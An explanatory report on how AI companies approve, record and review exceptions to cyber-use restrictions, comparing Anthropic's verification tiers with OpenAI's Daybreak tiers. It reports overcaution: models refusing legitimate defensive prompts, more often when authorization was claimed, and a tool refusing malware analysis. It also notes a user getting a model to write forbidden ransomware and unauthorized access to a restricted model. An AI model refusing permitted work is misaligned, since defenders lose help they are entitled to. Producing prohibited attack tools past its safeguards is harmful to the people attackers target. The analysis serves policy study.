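# How Exceptions to Restrictions on AI Use Are Approved, Recorded and Reviewed

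## What an exception process is, and what counts as erosion

An exception process is a procedure for giving a named person, organization or project permission to do something that a rule otherwise blocks. Drug law and export control have long had such processes. AI companies now run them for work in cybersecurity and biology, and governments run them for some public and military uses of AI. A persistent worry is that exceptions, each reasonable when granted, will together leave the rule with no effect.

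Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems so that they can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. A tester might discover a flaw in a client's mail server and ask an AI model for a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to get in, to show the client whether the flaw is dangerous in practice. A criminal who had found the same flaw would type the same request. Only the tester has a signed contract with the client, and the prompt doesn't include it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the milder example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which can be the start of a repair or of an attack.

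A tester who mentions the contract may be more likely to be refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that claimed authorization ("I'm on the blue team") and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused some of the refusals. They guess that attackers so often pretend to be authorized that models have learned to distrust the claim.

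The models in that test date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the underlying difficulty does not depend on the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that whatever a system infers from the conversation rests on text that the user supplied and could have made up. A model that believed every claim of authorization would give access to anyone who learned to make one. The missing facts have to come from outside the conversation, and an exception process is a way to get them.

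### Categorical limits and conditional restrictions

A conditional restriction blocks a kind of use by default but allows it for approved applicants, while a categorical limit forbids it for everyone, with no way to get approval.

Anthropic drew both kinds of line in the filters for its model Claude Fable 5. The filters aimed to stop ransomware, malware development and sabotage of power or water systems because such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. They also aimed to stop penetration testing and exploit development, but for a different reason. Such work is dual use, meaning it can serve protective or harmful ends, and whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and under what authorization. Anthropic expected to keep this second block, which covers the tester's request, until it had better ways to confine access to "known good actors".

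The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Anthropic classed defense evasion, which means hiding an attack from security software, as prohibited, while granting that defenders use it regularly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets the terms for vetted security professionals. Its list of activities that no applicant can unlock is shorter and does not name defense evasion, though the company's general usage policy still applies. So the label "prohibited" does not show whether a limit is categorical, meaning that no applicant, however well qualified, can get past it.

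In a trusted access program, an AI company reduces a model's safeguards for users it has vetted. Safeguards are the refusals, automated filters and monitoring that block or flag harmful requests. A waiver is an authorized official's written decision to exempt someone from a requirement in a given case.

### From application to appeal

The tester starts with an application, which states who is asking and for what. An application serves no one well if the stated purpose is so broad that any later use would fit it. Some people who would qualify never find out that they can apply. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes finding Anthropic's program by accident, because the error message for a refused request included a link to the form. Approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" came a few days after registration.

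The evidence for the statement may be an identity document, a professional certificate or an attestation, which is the applicant's signed statement that a condition holds. The approver may or may not check an attestation. Evidence can be forged, but genuine evidence can also mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug-bounty payments, the rewards that firms pay for reports of flaws, from companies the extortionist had broken into. If the claim is true, the payment records were genuine and looked just like those an honest researcher would have offered. An approver can also make the opposite error and reject people who do honest work but cannot produce the right document, perhaps because their country does not issue it.

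An approver then decides. They may have a reason to say yes because they also sell the product, or to say no because they would be blamed for an attack, and they can give similar applicants different answers. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies treat similarly situated parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances. Sometimes an applicant gets no decision. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes one university's rule that staff must consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked about a 25-seat workspace that an AI company had already awarded, and 18 days later had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case reported by the applicant, but anyone who has worked in a large institution will find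 it plausible.

An approval usually comes with conditions, such as a list of permitted uses, a cap on the number of users or consent to logging. A condition has little effect if nobody can check it. The most important condition for the tester is that the owner of the target system has agreed to the attack, but the AI company normally sees the prompts and not the agreement.

The record shows who got what, why and until when. Without it, an outsider cannot tell a careful process from a careless one. ACUS recommends explaining individual decisions in writing and making the explanations public as far as practicable. AI access programs fall far short of that, at least in academia. Lavinda coded the public terms of ten programs that offer researchers AI models or computing power, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasted, and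 seven reported no measure of use or outcome. Most of these programs provide credits and seats and don't lift safeguards, so the figures are only indirect evidence about exceptions.

Monitoring compares what approved users do with what they said in their application. It can miss misuse, and it can also collect too much information, since a tester's prompts describe a client's weaknesses and the client may not want another company to store those prompts. Monitoring also has to catch people who never applied. Anthropic reports that attackers stole an API key, the credential with which software calls a model, and used it for roughly three weeks, and a key with reduced safeguards would be more useful to attackers.

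Permissions tend to last longer than the reasons for granting them. A contract ends or a tester changes employer, but the access stays unless someone has to renew it. ACUS therefore wants agencies to announce how long every waiver lasts, even if it lasts indefinitely. Revocation ends access early, but it can come after the harm is done. It can also worry honest users who have no way to predict it. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In an appeal, a second reviewer considers a refusal or revocation. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which is different from an appeal. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a document, but it does much less for someone the reviewer misjudged.

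### Widening, revision, erosion and leakage

Four different things can happen to a limit once exceptions to it exist, and arguments about "slippery slopes" tend to run them together.

- *Widening* means more approvals, or more approved users, under unchanged criteria. A program approves 100 testing firms one year and 1,000 the next, all against the same checklist.
- *Revision* is an open decision, with stated reasons, to change the criteria or the limit. In April 2026 OpenAI announced new access tiers, levels of approval with their own permitted uses and checks, under which more verification unlocks more capability. As Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported, some partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions.
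- *Erosion* means that people come to accept uses which the limit existed to stop, although nobody has openly decided, with reasons, to change it. Reviewers pass one tester who lacks the client's written consent because the case is urgent, then pass others out of habit, while the published rule still demands consent.
- *Leakage* is restricted use by people whom nobody approved, or use beyond what an approval covers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of members of a private online forum got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Fortune (2026) noted.

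Leakage is a failure of enforcement. The Mythos intruders didn't change anyone's view of who should have the model. Erosion is a change in what approvers treat as normal, and it can happen without a break-in or a lie on a form. Revision is an open, reasoned decision to change a limit. It can be a mistake, and it can loosen a limit far more than years of gradual drift, but critics can see it and argue with it.

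The number of approvals can rise without any erosion. Suppose 200 firms apply in the first year and 2,000 in the second, and half meet the criteria each year. Approvals rise tenfold, but the standard hasn't changed. Now suppose there are 100 approvals in both years, but 30 of the firms approved in the second year lack evidence the rule requires. The limit is eroding even though the number of approvals is the same. The approval rate is only slightly more informative, because it also rises when applicants learn how to fill in the form. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check the files against the criteria.

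One of Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 fits none of the four terms neatly. Anthropic meant its filters to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find. As rival models improve, the rule allows more, even though its wording stays the same. This is hard to call erosion, because the company explained in advance that once many models can find a flaw, it is better to let this one find and fix it too. But if several companies each tie their limits to what the others have released, all the limits could loosen together without anyone having decided how far they should loosen overall.

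### What researchers proposed in 2025

OpenAI's trusted-access program for cybersecurity began as a pilot in February 2026. Researchers had sketched much of the machinery the year before.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes giving approved users access to dangerous capabilities while blocking people who would use them for severe harm. Limiting a model to a small group also withholds its harmless abilities, and deleting the dangerous knowledge could make it useless to legitimate researchers. The proposal is based on university review, in which scientists who plan dual-use research submit their protocols to a review body for approval. An AI developer would first write a policy on which uses deserve access. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, and the developer would check identities much as banks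 do, using government ID, lists of known terrorists and the person's past queries. After approval, the developer would keep comparing queries with the stated purpose and watch for signs that banks already look for, such as a jump in volume or a change in who owns the account.

Shah and colleagues described a system in which everyone can use the same model, with a permission check that runs only when a request touches a dual-use capability. The check establishes whether the user has passed review. It is separate from the model's training to refuse, so a cleverly worded prompt is not enough to get past it. Shah and colleagues called the whole area nascent, and their section on access restrictions includes no time limit for approvals and no appeal process.

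Wybitul, at ETH Zurich, objects instead that filters judging content alone refuse honest specialists and let through what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful question into several that each look innocent. Wybitul proposes tying verification to categories of output. In an example from biology, basic knowledge is open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer as the model produces it, checks the user's credentials, and refuses or logs more closely if those credentials are insufficient.

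Wybitul's argument is strongest where the filter would have refused anyway. Asking for credentials there removes no one's existing access, and it need not reduce safety if the checks deter nearly all adversaries. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which nobody had tested. The scheme does restrict access where answers are now available without credentials, but Wybitul estimated that only 0.85% of queries would face the extra step even if every question about pathogens required verification. Wybitul also concedes that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that certificates available in only some countries would exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere.

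In the same year, policy researchers proposed graded access for cyber defenders, which they called differential access. They complained that developers looked at how attackers might use a capability but rarely asked which defenders could safely have it. Attackers can use freely downloadable models or steal better ones, so a block that only law-abiding people obey puts defenders at a disadvantage. Under the proposal, a developer weighs how capable the model is against how well a defender can secure it and how many other people depend on that defender. Makers of operating systems might get the full model with few safeguards. The penetration tester, one level below, would get help proving that a flaw is exploitable but not planning a campaign against a named target. The general public would keep the ordinary safeguards.

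This scheme covered the later stages more fully than the other two did. Approval could lapse when a particular job was done, and an outside body could vet applicants who compete with the developer. Its weak point is fairness, because schools and water utilities are frequent targets with small security teams, and a test of maturity means they get access last unless a better-equipped supplier uses the model on their behalf.

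### Five questions for any exception process

The same questions apply to a company's vetting form, a military contract and the federal review of pathogen research. Who decides, and do they benefit from approving the exception? What evidence do they rely on, and does anyone check it? How long does the permission last before someone must review it? What public record would let an outsider notice that practice had moved away from the rule?

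Some restrictions allow no exceptions. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which knock a service offline, for every user at every tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a limit on the systems themselves. It would open the most capable models only to identified users, with logging and revocable access, and it adds a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules. If a process allows exceptions to every restriction, how much those restrictions limit use depends entirely on the people who grant the approvals.

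## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic blocks the models it sells to the general public from doing most cybersecurity work. Its Cyber Verification Program lifts some of those blocks for people and organizations it has vetted. In April 2026, about 50 organizations had permission to use Mythos, its strongest line of models for finding and exploiting software flaws. By December, individual bug hunters with a passport and a paid subscription could also apply for access to Mythos.

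According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos 5.2 model is the same underlying system as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Approval changes how much the model's filters let through, and the amount depends on the tier. Users don't need approval to have Claude, Anthropic's family of models, review their own code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts.

### The three tiers

In early December 2026 Anthropic described the tiers like this:

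| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
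| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The limits of 75 and 25 apply to seats. In Claude Console, the company's platform for developers, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organization that exceeds its limit loses program access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. An organization may add only people from the team it named in its application.

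Defense Access is much looser. On a Team subscription it applies to every user in the organization, and Anthropic suggests giving it to developers and other employees whose work borders on security. Anthropic has verified the organization and the person who filled in the form, but that person's colleagues get the reduced safeguards because they work there.

The program is most restrictive for people who work alone. An individual can get only Defense Access, which does not include penetration testing. For that access, a freelance tester would have to register a firm. A small firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

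### Following an application

A penetration tester who wants a working exploit for a client's mail server needs Red Team Access, which the tester's firm has to apply for. An owner or administrator of the firm's account submits one application for the whole organization and cannot edit or cancel it afterwards. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They also describe what the team does and how it will use Claude.

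Then comes the evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, in its own name:

- authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a recent CVE credit, meaning that the catalogue names the firm as the finder of a flaw
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

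A smaller firm with none of these must supply public information about its services and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, in addition to the two certified testers and the year-old registration.

Companies that attack their own systems with an in-house team must provide more evidence. They show that they have a working security program, for example with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They give the team's approximate size and its leader's name, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They also provide certifications, public work or a redacted test report. Government teams provide much the same evidence, except for proof of a company security program.

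If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it receives that tier while reviewers consider the rest of its request. If Anthropic turns the firm down, the firm keeps any lower tier it has and can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

By default, the program covers only "internal use", even for firms approved for Red Team Access. This means the firm's own code, products and infrastructure, plus bug-bounty research that it does independently. Work for customers, such as testing a client's mail server, needs another application, with a target turnaround of about one week. The usual route is a "managed service", in which only the firm's staff prompt the model and see its raw output, and the client receives finished work that those staff have reviewed. The firm must explain how the service runs, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. A firm that serves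 clients without this approval can be removed from the program.

This second approval covers the firm's penetration-testing service as a whole, so the firm does not have to ask Anthropic again for each new client.

### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

Anthropic verifies identity directly. It also prefers professional evidence that it can confirm without the applicant's help, such as an entry in a public registry or a page on the certificate issuer's own site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks make it hard to invent a testing firm quickly, but a CVE credit is evidence of skill at finding flaws, and a criminal with that skill could earn one too.

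Applicants attest to most of the security controls. A Red Team applicant attests that its staff sign in to company accounts with phishing-resistant methods, on devices the organization controls. It also attests that it restricts outbound network traffic and runs background checks. Specialized applicants also attest to single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic's instructions do not mention inspecting any of these controls.

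Software enforces a few of the conditions. The Console counts seats and keeps a workspace inactive until its API key settings meet the tier's rules. Red Team Access requires the keys to be turned off, although the application only asks the firm to attest that it replaces them every seven days. The setting is the better safeguard because it works even if the attestation is false.

The remaining question is whether the system's owner has consented to the test. In-house and government teams confirm that they get authorization for each test. Anthropic's evidence list for testing firms doesn't include even that confirmation, though the program terms may cover it. A redacted contract from last year proves only that the firm had a client then, not that the owner of its next target has agreed. Anthropic could ask for the signed scope of every engagement, but it would then be collecting a list of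 who is testing which systems and when. Many clients would refuse to share that information, and many attackers would like to steal it.

### Retention, monitoring and withdrawal

Because Anthropic can't see the contract, it monitors prompts for misuse. To allow this, everyone in the program must accept data retention, which lasts 30 days by default for Mythos models. By default, Anthropic also requires participants to allow human review of anything the automated systems flag.

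In April the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company does not store their prompts. Over the summer these organizations could join by setting up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Since October, organizations that already hold an exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to use the whole program for internal work without retention. For now, they are also the only customers who can join on Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support the human review.

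Anthropic's longer-term answer is a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). The data would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls while Anthropic's software scans it. The system was not yet generally available in early December.

Approval relaxes safeguards only for the uses described in the submission, according to *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one applicant received on September 2. In the email, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the exception if activity goes beyond those uses. The current terms leave that decision to the company's sole discretion. Approved users also remain subject to Anthropic's general *Usage Policy* (2026), which allows the company to suspend or terminate access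 if it suspects a violation.

Neither the email nor the December instructions set an end date for access, and the instructions don't promise notice or a hearing before Anthropic withdraws it. In the summer Anthropic offered an appeal form to applicants it had wrongly turned down, but its current guidance for refused applicants mentions only reapplying.

### The US government's part in Specialized reviews

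Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no deadline. Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves, and this is the only tier for which it describes an outside party taking part in the decision. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers, and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power company doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, because Anthropic considers Defense Access right for most infrastructure operators.

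The company does not say which agency takes part, what the agency considers or whether it can veto an applicant. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), which translates Anthropic's comparison table into Korean, lists allied governments, systemically important banks and some security firms among the tier's intended users. Foreign organizations are therefore eligible in principle, and the US government is involved in the selection.

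Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, opened with members who had not gone through this review as new applicants. They came from Project Glasswing, the earlier invitation-only program, and moved into the tier on October 6. Anthropic explained that month that they did not need reapproval for current models. They had passed some vetting when Anthropic chose them under older criteria, but nothing indicates that each of them met the new test of needing to attack critical systems.

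### From 50 organizations to individual applicants

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026 (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It let organizations that maintain critical software use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The roughly 50 participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. That month, people whom Anthropic had not approved gained access to Mythos.

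The Cyber Verification Program also began in April. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 with filters that scanned requests in real time. Professionals whose work set off those filters could apply to have them relaxed. The program initially offered only one level of access, which did not include Mythos.

On June 2 Anthropic added 150 organizations to Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then.

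*Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the cyber abilities of a model like Mythos. Anthropic expanded access anyway because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. If so, keeping Mythos to a small group would protect the public only temporarily, and defenders outside the group would lose time they needed.

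Later in June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to Glasswing members. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reported that Anthropic did so in collaboration with the US government and already planned a wider trusted-access program. Federal restrictions then temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5.

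Anthropic set out the plan on August 21. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is highest when a user can prompt and steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do far less harm. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5 through its own code-scanning product and invited security companies to build the model into theirs. It promised vetted defenders fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models within weeks, "with Mythos-class access to follow".

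That access came on October 6, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged the two programs into the present three tiers and opened Mythos 5.1 in all of them, including the one that accepts individuals. Anthropic's stated reason was that defenders need the most powerful tools too. Anthropic made this revision openly, but it's hard to reconcile with the argument from August. A lone researcher with Defense Access prompts Mythos directly, which is the situation Anthropic had called riskiest less than seven weeks earlier. The tier's remaining filters now have to provide the protection that a restricted interface would have given.

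Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey.

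Outsiders were less impressed. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck tracked 225 flaws linked to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited fewer than 0.5% of them. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them in time. Blanco also cites The Register's calculation that only 516 of 5,674 confirmed flaws were listed as patched. Anthropic replied that patches were undercounted because fewer than half the partners had reported them. Either way, the number of flaws found overstates the benefit until someone installs the fixes.

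### What no approval unlocks

Anthropic rewrote its list of forbidden uses when it introduced the tiers.

- *Summer 2026.* Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives two examples of prohibited use: mass data exfiltration, which means copying large amounts of data out of someone's systems, and writing ransomware. The approval email of September 2 adds command-and-control infrastructure, the servers through which an attacker directs machines after breaking into them.
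- *October 2026.* The new list in Anthropic's instructions rules out destroying data or devices on a large scale, knocking services offline, causing damage in the physical world, extortion, interfering in elections, and any request whose stated aim is malicious.

The summer examples are techniques, whereas the October entries are mostly harms and intentions. The change makes little difference to criminals. For example, the new list still forbids a ransomware gang's work because the gang commits extortion. According to Blanco, Red Team Access also keeps real-time blocks on physical damage and mass disruption, including the deployment of ransomware.

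The difference looks substantive for a professional tester. Red teams routinely set up command-and-control servers during authorized exercises because, to imitate an intruder realistically, they need a way to direct the machines they have taken over. They may also copy out dummy data to see whether anyone notices. In early September Anthropic told an approved user that command-and-control infrastructure would stay blocked even for approved users. A month later it had dropped the item from the list and created a tier for "adversary emulation" and "offensive tool development". Those two phrases seem to include command-and-control servers, since it's hard to see what they would cover otherwise, but Anthropic has not named the servers as permitted.

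The new entries probably restrict little that was allowed before, because the general usage policy already applied to approved users. Both lists are also incomplete, as the words "such as" or "including" before the items show. In the summer prohibition, Anthropic wrote only that applicants could not adjust these blocks through "self-serve application", which leaves open whether a large customer could negotiate an adjustment some other way.

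In the summer, Anthropic justified its prohibitions by saying that these activities are almost always malicious and have little or no defensive use. That was a poor description of command-and-control servers, and Anthropic may well have been right to drop them from the prohibitions. But the October instructions do not explain the change, and Anthropic's reasons for the wider program concern who should have access, not which techniques should stay prohibited. Unless Anthropic explained the decision elsewhere, it gave no reason for allowing a use it had prohibited, which is part of what erosion means. This would be a mild case, because the new permission goes only to organizations that have passed a stricter check than the one in September.

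### Where the rules became stricter

When the program had a single tier, one approval covered "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases". Penetration testing now requires Red Team Access, which calls for professional evidence and has a seat limit and a longer wait. In October, customers on Team subscriptions could still get this access, according to the comparison table that PyTorchKR translated. By December, Anthropic had limited it to Enterprise and API customers.

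The next change, on December 15, 2026, affects Defense Access. Until then, users need any form of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, they must sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware security key, whose response a fake login page can't capture and reuse. Long-lived API keys will no longer work. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to a system that gives their software short-lived credentials as needed.

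These rules are meant to keep access from leaking to people Anthropic hasn't approved. In the case Anthropic described earlier in the year, the thief used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. A key that expires after seven days would have cut that time by at least two thirds, and a credential that lasts minutes or hours is of little use to a thief. Stronger sign-in makes it more likely that the person using the access works for the approved organization, but it doesn't stop an approved user from misusing that access.

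Anthropic loosened some rules after October. It began accepting applications for "constrained" products, for which it had taken only expressions of interest in October. In these products, a company's customers use a defensive tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

### Complaints from practitioners

The filters block some plainly defensive work. AppSec Santa asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain how a worm stole credentials. The worm searched for Claude Code's own files, among others. Claude Code refused and linked to the verification program. Defense Access now covers malware analysis, but analysts must still apply before they can use Claude to study an attack that may already be under way.

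Approved users can still be blocked, as Anthropic has said in every version of its guidance. In the summer it added that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic gives blocked users a checklist, since many turn out to be signed in to the wrong account or to lack a setting that their administrator has to switch on. Users with other problems can report false alarms through a form offered in the September email. Staff review these reports and use them to adjust the filters.

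Helton had the opposite complaint. After approval in April, Helton got Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, which the approval explicitly excluded, and concluded that the controls were closer to a suggestion than a hard limit. Helton also found that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This was one person's test of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and it doesn't show how often the filter failed. It does show that in April the software did not fully enforce the written prohibition. Anthropic's published answers cover legitimate work that its filters block, but contain little about forbidden work that gets through.

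The evidence rules also favor people whose work is public, because they can easily link to a CVE credit or a conference talk. Someone who has spent ten years testing banks under confidentiality agreements may have neither. Anthropic partly makes up for this by accepting certifications, redacted reports and client references, but a redacted report is harder to check than a registry entry, so private testers probably wait longer.

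It is less clear how much a public record counts for individuals. In October, Claims Journal described Defense Access as open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's December instructions ask individuals for identification, a description of their work and acceptance of the terms, but not for such a record. They do advise applicants to make their bug-bounty profiles public. Applicants can't tell whether reviewers still look for a record of reported vulnerabilities.

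### What Anthropic does not publish

The program's public documents do not give the number of applications, approvals, denials or revocations, or the rate of misuse among approved users. In October Anthropic published general grounds for refusal. It said it considers whether the applicant's main business is defense, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, and whether someone might divert the access or a government might compel the applicant to hand it over. It also said it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The list did not show how often each ground decided a case, and by December it was no longer in the instructions.

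Approvals become public when the recipients choose to announce them. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, a security company, announced its acceptance in August. Firms that Anthropic turned down have no reason to announce it. Anthropic also publishes reports on abuse of its models, and its *Security* page describes the September report as case studies from the preceding eight months. Case studies can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not whether approved users do it more or less often than other users, or whether the rate changed when the tiers opened.

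Almost the only public sign of how many applications the program receives is the delay in Red Team reviews, which Anthropic attributes to high demand. Reviewers are most tempted to accept a weak certificate or an old client reference when they have a backlog. If that were happening, no one outside Anthropic could tell from the figures it publishes.

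## OpenAI's trusted-access programs for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI runs one trusted-access program for cybersecurity and two for biology. The cybersecurity program started in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak Access. It accepts both individuals and organizations. The biology programs accept only institutions, including university labs, and OpenAI asks them more about how they supervise their staff.

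### Standard use, Blue and Red

Ordinary customers can use OpenAI's models to review code, suggest patches and plan defenses under standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work that tends to trigger those safeguards, such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development.

What a tier changes depends on the model. OpenAI sells general-purpose models with names such as Sol, Luna and Astra, and a line of Cyber models that it trains for security work. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed these combinations:

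| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
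| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

Blue has no effect on the newest general-purpose models. A Blue user has to choose between the latest model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue users but has not given a date. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so they cannot yet get reduced refusals on that model.

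GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable of the security models, needs its own approval on top of Red. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI would start with a small number of customers because of concern about what attackers could do with the model.

Automated filters may block a request before the model answers, or the model may refuse it because OpenAI trained it to. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, the Blue tier removed the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol but left the trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%.

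Blue made almost no difference for the hardest requests, which fits its defensive purpose. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with defensive work, and a completed request did not necessarily get a good answer.

Anthropic's tiers change the filters around a single model, whereas OpenAI also gives Red customers a different model that is trained to comply more often. One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a tool that bypasses Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, with no mention of a client or authorization. GPT-5.6 Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Such a tool can serve legitimate or malicious purposes, so much of the judgment about a Red user's purpose has to happen earlier, when OpenAI decides whether to approve the organization.

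### From the form to the switch

An organization first fills out an intake form. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the person named on the form to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides which tiers the organization may use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Red customers must require their staff to use single sign-on. By default, software that calls GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved network addresses.

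Every Daybreak control is off by default, so approval alone changes nothing for users. An administrator turns each control on for chosen staff or for a particular software project. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users signed in through ChatGPT must also turn on a setting before making a request.

With earlier models, requests from an enabled project got the highest available tier unless the developer chose otherwise. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request gets standard safeguards unless it asks for Daybreak. A bank can therefore limit reduced safeguards to six security analysts, who use them only when they need to. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, covers every user on a Team subscription. OpenAI's arrangement still depends on the administrator, who can save time by enabling Daybreak for a much larger group than the work requires.

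The switches also let OpenAI relax an older rule. In June, *Trusted Access for Cyber* told customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. They can now keep that work in a separate project within an account that also serves their own customers.

### What participants sign

Organizations accept terms when they apply. In the version on OpenAI's enterprise form in August 2026, the customer warrants that the application is true and correct "in all respects", while the employee who signs confirms only that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge after due inquiry. An honest mistake could therefore put the customer in breach.

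The duty to report changes is just as strict. Customers must tell OpenAI about "material changes" to their answers, but the next sentence makes it a material breach not to report any change in writing. Read literally, that would put a firm in material breach for forgetting to report a new contact person. OpenAI seems unlikely to end a customer's access over that, but the wording would allow it.

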